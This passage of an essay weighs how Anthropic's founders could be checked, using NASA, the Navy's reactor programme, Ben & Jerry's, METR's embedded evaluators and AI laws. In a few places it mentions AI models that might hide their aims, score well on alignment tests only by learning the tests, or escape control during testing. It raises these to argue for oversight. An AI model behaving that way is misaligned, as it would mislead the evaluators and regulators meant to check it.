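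Google decided the outcome because it held all the formal power. DeepMind's founders had sold their shares, so they could only try to persuade Google or threaten to leave. They also depended on Google's money, and few other investors could have covered DeepMind's costs. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off a debt of about £1.1 billion for it that year.

Hassabis stayed at Google, which merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab in 2023, after ChatGPT's success, and put him in charge of the combined lab. He may well have more influence over AI's safety there than he would have had running a small independent institute. Amodei makes much the same argument for keeping Anthropic at the frontier.

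The ban on military use didn't last. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, but Google didn't. In February 2025 Google removed a promise not to build weapons from its AI principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the post that announced the new version. Employees had forced OpenAI's board to reverse itself in 2023, but more than 90% of the staff had signed their letter, and the company's largest investor wanted the same thing.

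The most important difference between Anthropic and DeepMind is that Anthropic's founders never sold control. They obtained their 50.1% of the general vote while investors were still eager to buy. Anthropic has no parent company that could end the Trust the way Google ended DeepMind's talks. For anyone who mainly fears an impatient owner, DeepMind's experience is the best argument for the founders' special share.

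DeepMind's history doesn't justify leaving founders unchecked. Hassabis and his colleagues wanted a body that could overrule Google, and the ethics board in the original agreement would also have limited their own control over the technology. They asked for most of their independence after the sale, when Google no longer had a reason to grant it. Anthropic's trustees could be in a similar position if they wanted more power over the founders, who already have their votes and the investors' money.

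Legal independence might not have given DeepMind's founders much. OpenAI's nonprofit board was legally fully independent of Microsoft in 2023, but it still lost when Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. An independent DeepMind would still have needed someone to pay for its computers, most likely Google. Anthropic has more money of its own than either company had then, but it rents much of its computing capacity from Google and other suppliers, and its founders' votes give it no leverage in those negotiations.

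## Committed leaders and independent checks outside AI

AI companies are too young to show what happens to a founder's standards after the founder has gone, but some older organisations can. Hyman Rickover, a naval officer, ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from 1948 until he retired in 1982, and the rules that preserve his way of working are still in force.

### Rickover's standards after Rickover

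By 2003 the Navy had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). The board, which was investigating the loss of a space shuttle, used the Navy as an example of how to manage a dangerous technology. The Navy did lose two nuclear-powered submarines, in 1963 and 1968. Two months after the first loss, it started a separate programme to prevent flooding.

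If 5,500 reactor-years pass without an accident, the true accident rate is probably below about one in 1,800 per reactor-year. An AI company can't offer that kind of reassurance yet, because even thirty releases without a catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of nearly 10% per release.

The day after Rickover retired, President Reagan signed an executive order to preserve the programme's "basic structure, policies, and practices". The text, published by the Reagan Library (1982), has four provisions that matter here:

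- One person directs both halves of the programme, in the Navy and in the Department of Energy.
- The director must have technical experience of naval nuclear propulsion.
- The term is eight years, and the Secretaries of the Navy and of Energy can end it early only if both agree.
- The director is responsible for reactor safety and can go directly to either Secretary, over the heads of the officials in between.

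In October 1984 Congress provided that the order would stay in force "until changed by law", wording now in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, so a president can no longer end the arrangement just by signing another order.

Rickover's standards came first, and the rules would have had little to preserve without them, which supports the view that a committed leader matters most. But Rickover couldn't bind his successors. A president and Congress did, and they had no stake in his reputation. Anthropic's founders have written many rules, but no outside body has made them hard for the founders' successors to change.

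The programme is also a poor example for anyone who wants to separate safety staff from the people who build things. Its director oversees reactor design, helps choose and train the operators, and is responsible for the reactors' safety. Jared Kaplan similarly combines research and safety at Anthropic. But the Columbia board approved of the Navy's arrangement because it kept technical authority away from managers who worried about cost and schedule. Kaplan owns shares whose value depends partly on the schedule, and no pair of outside officials can dismiss him.

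Much of Rickover's influence survived through people. In the Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, the head of the agency that helps run the naval nuclear propulsion programme, a former submarine officer, claims to be "a product of Rickover's nuclear Navy". The Columbia board found that the programme's leaders asked for minority opinions and expected management to criticise the plan when nobody disagreed. They had also taught more than 5,000 people about NASA's Challenger accident. Anthropic's founders could build habits like these without anyone's permission.

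The Navy had two advantages that Anthropic lacks. Taxpayers paid for the reactors, so the programme didn't have to sell anything to fund the next reactor. Its engineers also understood reactors well enough to write down what made one safe, whereas Anthropic keeps revising its rules partly because nobody knows how to measure the danger. Locking a founder's practices into law for forty years suits a mature technology better than a new one.

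Rivalry is less of a difference between the US nuclear submarine program and AI companies than it might seem, because the Soviet navy was building nuclear submarines too. The Soviets had several serious reactor accidents, and the Americans did not relax their standards to keep up with them.

### NASA's safety staff and the Columbia accident

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The board that investigated the accident thought managers should instead have had to prove the shuttle was safe.

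Foam had been hitting space shuttles for 22 years, and because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem, which is a clear example of drift. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA's independent checks had also weakened, "slowly and unintentionally".

NASA's safety offices depended largely on the shuttle programme for their money, and the programme decided how much safety work to buy from them. One official at the Johnson Space Center had four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and NASA expected him to assess his own activities independently. NASA had a strong formal commitment to safety, and its officials first told the Columbia accident board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". But during Columbia's last flight, the safety staff at the key meetings were largely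 silent.

Outside reviewers complained in 1986, 1990 and 1999 that NASA's safety oversight lacked independence. After the first complaint, which followed the Challenger accident, NASA created a safety office at headquarters but didn't give it direct authority over safety work elsewhere. As a result, the office was mostly ineffective as a check for 17 years.

The programme could also waive its own requirements. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 listed hazards that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, or 77%. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Some waivers were unavoidable, because engineers can't redesign every part of a spacecraft. But the people who granted them were also responsible for keeping launches on schedule.

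The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in a report by the journalist Graham Warwick. The table compares some of the powers the board intended for the authority with Anthropic's arrangements.

| Power the board wanted independent engineers to have | Who has it at Anthropic |
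|---|---|
| Set the technical standards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them |
| Decide what counts as a warning sign | Anthropic's specialists, under a policy that the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets |
| Confirm that a launch can go ahead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Draw money from outside the programme | Nobody, since Anthropic's executives set the safety budget |

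A year before the accident, a task force had suggested giving independent safety staff one of three "keys" needed for a launch. The board thought the plan imperfect but agreed that such staff should be able to stop a launch. No independent person holds such a key for an ordinary release at Anthropic. Kaplan probably holds one, but he isn't independent.

It is hard to tell how much the board's reforms helped. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but it had lost two in its first 113 flights. At that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would be about two in three even without the reforms.

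The board also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force and has no schedule or budget to protect. Rockets launched under this system failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial rockets, though some of that gap probably came from differences between the rockets themselves.

Anthropic's founders could fairly object that the Columbia accident is weak evidence about committed leaders, since the board found that the shuttle's managers showed little concern for safety during the mission. But the board also thought the programme was, in most cases, extremely aggressive about reducing danger. The programme was careful about engines and booster rockets, which had frightened people since Challenger, but complacent about foam. The founders might likewise be very careful about biological weapons and miss a less alarming danger.

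Independent engineers would also have been more useful at NASA than they might be at an AI company. Investigators could test a wing panel to see how much damage foam did. Nobody has an equally decisive test for whether a model is hiding its aims, so independent engineers at Anthropic would be as uncertain about that as the founders, even without the founders' incentives.

### Can guardians do too much?

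When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and Unilever had no right to remove them. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the term "mission guardians" for directors who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who answer to nobody else. They think guardians may do too much and hurt both the owners and the mission. The more common worry is that guardians will be too weak. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence*, for example, says OpenAI may already have drifted far from its first commitments despite its unusual structure.

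For two decades Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever kept their quarrels private. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. Then, in July 2021, they announced against Unilever's wishes that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli manufacturer, which also sold ice cream in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders.

At least half a dozen American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a short time, but it also published disappointing results that month, so the dispute can't explain the whole fall. In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli manufacturer everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, an outcome the directors had helped bring about by trying to end those sales.

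They later lost their seats too. Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in December 2025, and the new owner, Magnum, imposed a nine-year limit on directors' service that counted years already served, which removed the chair and two others. The remaining guardians resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, and in early 2026 the former directors were trying to challenge the changes in court.

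Fried told Gioino that the guardians "could do whatever they wanted", however much it damaged Unilever. He discloses in his paper that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. He and Reiter make the same argument about OpenAI's 2023 directors.

The best answer to Fried and Reiter is that the directors had too little power over the sales they wanted to stop. They could refuse to renew the manufacturer's licence, but Unilever controlled the business and could offer the manufacturer something better. If the directors had really been able to do whatever they wanted, the sales would have stopped. Their mission was also vague enough to be stretched. Fried and Reiter argue that it had never covered the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and it was explicitly "nonpartisan". A body that can hold back a dangerous model, and do little else, would have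 a narrower mission and more effective power.

Fried and Reiter accept that harm to investors isn't a failure by itself. They say that if guardians cost the owners money but advance the mission, the arrangement may have worked as intended. Losing $10 billion is a lot for a dispute about ice cream, but it could be worth it if it prevented an AI catastrophe.

The evidence is also very limited. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians of this kind, and investors were unable to remove the guardians at only two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. If each such arrangement had a 50% chance of ending in a public disaster, both would do so a quarter of the time.

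Ben Cohen, a co-founder of Ben & Jerry's, still wants the company to have an independent board. In Qoshe's *Why We Are Fighting For Ben & Jerry’s To Be Independent Again* (2026), he writes that the brand "cannot be separated from its values". He may be right about the brand, but the board he defends didn't stop the sales it objected to.

Fried and Reiter published their paper in May 2026, before Anthropic's founders had their special share. They treated the Long-Term Benefit Trust as the company's guardians, but their description now fits the founders at least as well. Investors can't outvote the founders, who decide how much profit to give up for the mission. The founders' own shares give them some reason to be careful with investors' money, a reason the Ben & Jerry's directors lacked.

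Fried and Reiter also expect guardians at one or two AI companies to do society little good, because other companies will rush to take any profitable opportunity the guarded ones give up. If they are right, restraint at Anthropic would achieve little unless its rivals followed, whether a founder or a trustee imposed it.

### How founder control ages

Many public companies have founders who can outvote everyone else, so researchers can compare them statistically. Most of these companies are dual-class, meaning some shares carry more votes than others.

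Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, studied American companies from 1980 to 2019. Dual-class companies had higher average valuations than companies whose shares carry equal votes when they first sold shares to the public, and the researchers found some evidence that founders' vision and leadership explained this. The advantage tended to fade as the companies aged. According to the Mendoza College of Business, an earlier version of the study, covering 1980 to 2015, found that the advantage had disappeared about six years after listing.

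The prices of high-vote shares also suggest that the costs of dual-class control to other shareholders grow as a company ages. Across 900 American dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015, or nearly 9,000 company-years, investors paid on average 4.3% more for a share with extra votes where both kinds of share traded. The difference was 3.3 percentage points larger at mature companies than at young ones, and people presumably pay more for control when they can get more out of it for themselves.

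But the average combines two different groups. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (2018), which summarises an earlier version of the Cremers study, reports that companies investors valued highly at listing showed no harm from unequal votes for at least ten years, while those that started at a discount stayed at one. It suggests that compulsory time limits on unequal votes may be useful for the discounted companies. Anthropic looks more like the first group, although nobody knows what investors would have paid for it without the founders' extra votes.

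Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argue that founder control should end after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend it. The best person to lead a company when it goes public may not be the best person twenty years later. Founders can also sell most of their stock while keeping their votes, and they then lose less money from their mistakes. They have little reason to step aside even if this would make the company more valuable, because they would lose all the benefits of control and receive only a small part of the gain.

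At Anthropic the gap between votes and ownership is already wide. Lichtenberg reports that the company put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, into its charitable fund. That implies that the seven founders' 1.68 billion shares are about 10% of the company. After giving away 80% of their stock, they would own about 2%. If a bad decision destroyed $100 billion of value, the founders would bear $10 billion of the loss now and $2 billion after their gifts.

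Finance researchers see this gap as a problem because it lets founders waste other people's money. It could help safety, because founders with less to lose are freer to delay a model, but they are also freer to spend the money on something foolish. The gap therefore makes the founders' judgement matter more.

The Council of Institutional Investors asked the Nasdaq exchange to require a seven-year time limit on dual-class shares, with up to seven more years if the minority shareholders agreed. R Street's *Time-Based Sunsets and the Problem of Early Unifications of Dual-Class-Share Structures* objected that such a rule could force a company to adopt equal voting too early. *Against Mandatory Sunset for Dual Class Firms* (2019) adds that the best 4% of listed companies account for the whole net gain of the US stock market since 1926. If time limits drove out the unusual founders behind even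 a few of those companies, the loss might exceed the savings at all the others.

That argument works well for the stock market, where an investor can own hundreds of companies and profit from the few that succeed. It works much less well for dangerous technology, where the rare outcome that matters most is a disaster, and owning shares in safer companies can't make up for it. An unusual founder whom nobody can stop may make both great success and disaster more likely.

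None of this research measured safety. A share price reflects what investors expect to earn, so a company can do very well for its shareholders while exposing the public to a risk it never pays for. The findings on age support the narrower claim that the benefits founders bring tend to fade even though their reasons for keeping control remain.

The founders' control of Anthropic has no fixed time limit, although their special share lapses if too few of them remain. Even a seven-year limit would have left them in control until November 2033, which may be too late to matter if Amodei's short timetable is right.

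## Ways to bind the founders

Most of the restraints proposed for Anthropic would need the founders' agreement, and the founders could later withdraw from many of them. This matters most if leaders' commitment to safety fades, because they will then want to escape the restraints. If leaders make honest mistakes, it matters more that whoever checks their decisions understands AI. Once the founders have left, a restraint helps only if it binds successors who never agreed to it.

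### A Trust with its own staff

The critic who found the Long-Term Benefit Trust unreassuring in 2025 also listed changes that would help. The critic was unsure only about the last one in the table, which seemed very costly.

| Proposal | Failure it addresses | Who could undo it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher inside Anthropic who works for the Trust | Honest error and drift | The Trust, or Anthropic by withdrawing access | Possible leaks, and wary colleagues |
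| Full-time staff for the Trust | Honest error and drift | Whoever pays them | Salaries |
| At least one full-time trustee, preferably an AI expert | Honest error and drift | The trustees, when terms come up each year | Few experts have no ties to an AI company |
| A promise by Dario Amodei not to fight his own removal | Drift | Amodei | Trustees might remove him by mistake |
| Choosing directors without telling Anthropic's leaders | Drift and replacement | The trustees | Less information about the candidates |

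The researcher would come from Anthropic's alignment science team and report regularly to the trustees. The critic wanted this person to be publicly named, to own no Anthropic stock, and to be someone Anthropic couldn't fire. The researcher would hear colleagues argue about a worrying result well before anyone wrote a report on it. But if colleagues stopped talking freely in front of the researcher, the trustees would learn little more than they do now.

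Anthropic could easily afford staff for the Trust. Twenty people at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. But if Anthropic's executives approved that budget every year, the staff would depend on them for money, as NASA's safety offices depended on the shuttle programme. An endowment would avoid this. At a 5% return, it would need $400 million to cover the cost, about half a percent of what the share sale raised.

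The critic thought the trustees should treat governing Anthropic as their main job. None of them is an AI safety specialist. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in mid-2026 that one of them, Ben Bernanke, had endorsed a book warning about losing control of AI, but a trustee can take that danger seriously and still be unable to tell whether a particular test rules it out.

A defender of the Trust, who had spent about a decade on nonprofit boards and similar committees, replied that it was meant as a backstop, not a management group. He was frustrated that critics of such bodies rarely knew how they normally work. The critic answered that a normally functioning board would be far from sufficient for AI this powerful. The critic seems to be right about the trustees' workload, because models can change a great deal between board meetings. But a trustee who spends every day at Anthropic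 may come to think like its staff, so one or two full-time trustees would be safer than five.

Amodei could easily promise employees that he wouldn't manoeuvre against the board or the Trust if they tried to remove him, and tell employees that they shouldn't either. He could still argue that the decision was wrong. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 because they had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but not the support of the staff, and this promise would address that problem. Amodei could break it, but the employees whose loyalty he was relying on would see him do so. The promise would be stronger if he made it publicly, and stronger still if the other six founders joined him, because employees might otherwise rally around them.

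The critic thought selecting directors in secret would work only if the Trust had its own staff to look for candidates. Secret selection would also now conflict with Anthropic's rules for one of the Trust's four seats, because the board's nominating committee has a right to object to the designated director.

Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a board can keep a list of people it could appoint in an emergency while it looks for a better candidate. If the trustees had such a list in May 2026, they chose not to use it for at least five months. They could decide in advance to fill any empty seat from the list after, say, 60 days. They wouldn't need anyone else's agreement, except perhaps for the designated seat.

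#### Publishing the agreements

One reason loops gave for publishing the Trust Agreement and the Voting Agreement is that the company's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, so the public has an interest in knowing who controls it. Delaware doesn't require the Trust to file anything publicly. The agreements could also settle practical questions, such as whether the founders' chosen successors inherit their power. Before the listing, the company's charter left the definition of "Founders" to the Voting Agreement, and a similar definition could determine the answer.

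Publication would mainly help with replacement and drift, because outsiders could see who inherits which power and notice if someone changed the rules. It would take almost no effort, and nobody can make a published document secret again. But it wouldn't give the trustees any new power.

Even with everything on the critic's list, including excellent staff and a frank researcher, a trustee could do little about an ordinary release except persuade directors. The obvious addition is to let the Trust hold back a model for a limited time, perhaps 60 days, a power resembling that of OpenAI's safety committee. Anthropic could put this right in the charter and require the Trust's consent to any change, so that the founders couldn't remove it alone. If the right were only in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the board could remove it. The Trust would occasionally delay a safe model, but a fixed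 limit would make this much less harmful than it would be under an open-ended veto.

### Auditors who report to the board

Sam Bowman called Anthropic's board its third line of defence. Companies normally give that role to internal audit, a team of employees who examine how well the company manages its risks and report to the board. If the board itself is the third line, it has no independent team to tell it what is happening.

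Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should set up internal audit teams. The auditors would be independent of senior management and would usually report to a committee of directors. They could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. Anthropic's existing safety and risk committee would be suitable, since neither of its two members is a founder.

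A model tester might ask whether a filter stops a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, while an auditor would ask whether the filter is switched on for everyone it is supposed to cover, who checks this and how often. Anthropic's filters didn't run on its contractors' conversations for about eleven months. Auditors look for this kind of lapse in banks, and finding it doesn't require any theory of how an AI model works.

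Internal audit would therefore help most with drift, especially when a company still has a rule but has stopped following it closely. It would help less with honest mistakes about what a model might do. An auditor could confirm that the right people signed a Risk Report without knowing whether its conclusion was true.

Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Some of that association may exist only because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. He also concedes that audits slow people down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that audits work only if individual auditors can recognise a bad practice.

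Anthropic's chief auditor would be at serious risk of capture if the executives hired the auditor, set the auditor's pay and decided what the auditor could see. The safety and risk committee could make those decisions instead. The founders could then remove the auditor only by persuading the committee or winning a vote of the whole board.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers how often audits should happen and whether to use employees or outsiders. Frequent audits annoy busy people, but the findings of infrequent audits soon go out of date. Outsiders are more independent, but each one is another person who could leak secrets. At Anthropic, a few permanent auditors with outside help might be a reasonable compromise.

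### METR's six staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR nearly the same access as its own employees. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

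Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Instead, evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of part of the August Risk Report. It can't veto METR's reports now, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and weaker rights to publish.

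Inside access matters because a model can do harm before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have prevented OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development.

#### How much Anthropic removed

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research gives some idea of what such access can achieve. Brinsa reports that from August to October Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers. METR did most of this work before the new terms, so the six embedded staff may get more access.

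In informal polls, employees said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Most of the METR team concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Leaders who hear every day how much faster employees work could easily misjudge how much faster the models are improving. An outsider with good access can correct that kind of honest error.

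The public can't check how METR reached its conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe the important gaps, but readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

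Brinsa describes Sam McCandlish as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in November 2026, so the job has apparently gone from Jared Kaplan back to McCandlish, who held it before him. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to move faster. This is a real safety argument, since faster rivals would make the race more dangerous, but a company protecting its trade secrets would also make it.

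Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, tested the argument by asking for METR's full report. Anthropic refused because publication could help other developers. Byrne (2026) replied on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that a confidential copy would avoid that problem, and asked for one by 11 December. His committee has little power over an American company, and members of parliament can leak documents. But the trustees have some power over Anthropic. They also owe duties to its mission and have no stake in a rival, so commercial secrecy is no reason to keep anything from them. If they routinely received METR's unredacted findings, they would at least see the same evidence as the evaluators.

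#### Who could send METR away

Bargaining over these arrangements started before any evaluators moved in. In September, Amodei promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". The next month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. One idea was to have the companies' employees watch the evaluators as they worked.

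OpenAI's four assessors have narrower access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question in the title with a flat no. Gyges wrote before the October terms, but they leave most of the objections standing:

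- METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.
- It has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- It accepts free use of the companies' models, which is worth a lot of money.
- Some of its funding traces back to investors in Anthropic, through a philanthropic organisation that Holden Karnofsky used to lead.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

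METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and it has published conclusions Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. For example, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR questioned the company's public claim that it hadn't crossed its own threshold for accelerated research. People can disagree even when they are friends, and a team of six can learn a lot if it chooses its questions well.

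The last objection is the most serious. METR admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with AI companies had influenced its process and some of its judgement calls. Bank examiners don't face this pressure, because a bank can't cancel their next visit. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a professional auditor enforceable powers beyond publication. Anthropic could also let the Trust decide whether METR stays, which would require almost nothing of the company and make the evaluators less dependent on the people they evaluate.

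Embedded evaluators are the best existing measure against honest error because they have both knowledge and access. They can also notice drift if they stay long enough. But the executives can send them away, and so could new leaders. Even if METR stays, it has no power to stop a model.

### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 with Anthropic's support. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain significant changes within 30 days. They must also describe the internal governance they use to make sure the framework is applied. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter revenue rate.

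SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company still writes them. Anthropic publishes a separate framework for this law and keeps the RSP as a voluntary policy, so the state can't fine it just for departing from the RSP. The company can also weaken a rule in the legal framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It therefore does more to prevent a company from drifting from its commitments or deceiving people about risk than to prevent honest mistakes.

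SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. A company can't punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports at least quarterly, except for any director accused in a report. An engineer who helps train models but has no safety duties might notice the same danger but lack this protection.

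The law may already have made Anthropic more open. The company said in a survey answer in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025) that it expected to soon share more about its whistleblowing policy. It published the policy in March 2026, although it might have done so without the law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says more about how a company should be organised. The code is voluntary, and Anthropic signed it in 2025. A signatory should have directors or another independent body oversee its risk management, and have an internal audit team or something similar check whether it is adequate. The executive who monitors risk shouldn't also be responsible for research or product development. Signatories should also tell staff about the whistleblowing policy every year and not retaliate against people who take concerns to the authorities.

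McCandlish and Kaplan would be poorly suited to that monitoring role, because McCandlish helps train the models and Kaplan helps lead the research. Anthropic may have given the role to somebody else, and the code allows other ways to meet its aims. But the European drafters evidently saw the same problem that critics see in a founder approving models he helped build.

Anthropic could leave the code, but it would still have to comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine would be about $1 billion, based on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The European Commission can also require a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Neither the founders nor their successors can cancel these powers, although European officials may hesitate to use them against a company whose models European businesses rely on.

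### What the American bills would add

Congress hadn't passed a comparable law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. States could keep stricter rules.

| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
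| MONITOR Act | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for what models do to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would help most with an honest error shortly before a release. Anthropic would have to convince someone who didn't build the model, and an unsure official could ask for more evidence before the release went ahead. But an approval requirement for releases would come too late to stop a model from escaping during testing. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be better placed to notice that kind of problem, and Anthropic couldn't remove them.

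Liability would help more with drift than with error. If a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, its developer should expect to pay $1 billion on average, which is a good reason to test longer. But if the leaders sincerely believe the chance is 1 in 10,000, they will expect to pay only $10 million and will probably release the model. Liability also can't work for a catastrophe so large that the company couldn't pay or nobody was left to sue.

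Another drawback is that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, little would change before the middle of 2028, and the founders may have made some of their most important decisions by then.

### Can only a government bind the founders?

Gyges favors government regulation because "you cannot simply opt out of legally required oversight". On this view, every internal arrangement eventually depends on whether people at Anthropic still accept it. Gyges adds that societies rarely let industries regulate themselves, and that entertainment is an exception because government control would threaten free speech.

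After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up their own organisation to inspect and rate one another's plants. It worked alongside a government regulator that could shut a plant down, so an operator who ignored a bad rating still had the regulator to fear. METR's staff at Anthropic don't yet have the backing of such a regulator.

Governments can also use their power badly. In the Pentagon dispute, the government punished Anthropic for keeping limits on its models. A regulator that wanted the United States to stay ahead of China might approve risky models quickly and treat a cautious company as a nuisance. Gyges's comparison with banks also gives a reason to doubt government oversight, since American bank examiners had offices inside several of the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis and didn't prevent it.

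Officials may also know too little. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing and verifying has outpaced the science. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to do well on tests. AI inspectors have no accepted standard like the one financial auditors use to check a company's accounts. METR's staff have the same problem, so the lack of a standard is no reason to leave the decision to evaluators whom Anthropic invited, or to the founders.

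Cotra's worry is a reason to publish more evidence while the science is young, so that many researchers can look for mistakes. It is also a reason to begin with rules that officials can enforce without settling the hardest questions. They don't need a theory of machine deception to find out whether a company fired a whistleblower, switched off its filters or sent its evaluators home.

Capture is harder to avoid, because most people who understand the newest models have worked at an AI company, hope to work at one or have friends there. Higher government salaries and a waiting period before inspectors could join a company would help, but the waiting period would also deter some good candidates. Several inspectors with different backgrounds would be harder to capture than one, though they would cost more and might disagree.

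Congress could also build on Anthropic's acceptance of embedded evaluators. A short law could require the company to keep them, bar it from dismissing them without an official's consent and let that official settle disputes about redactions. The founders would still control research and releases, losing only the power to end an arrangement they say they want.
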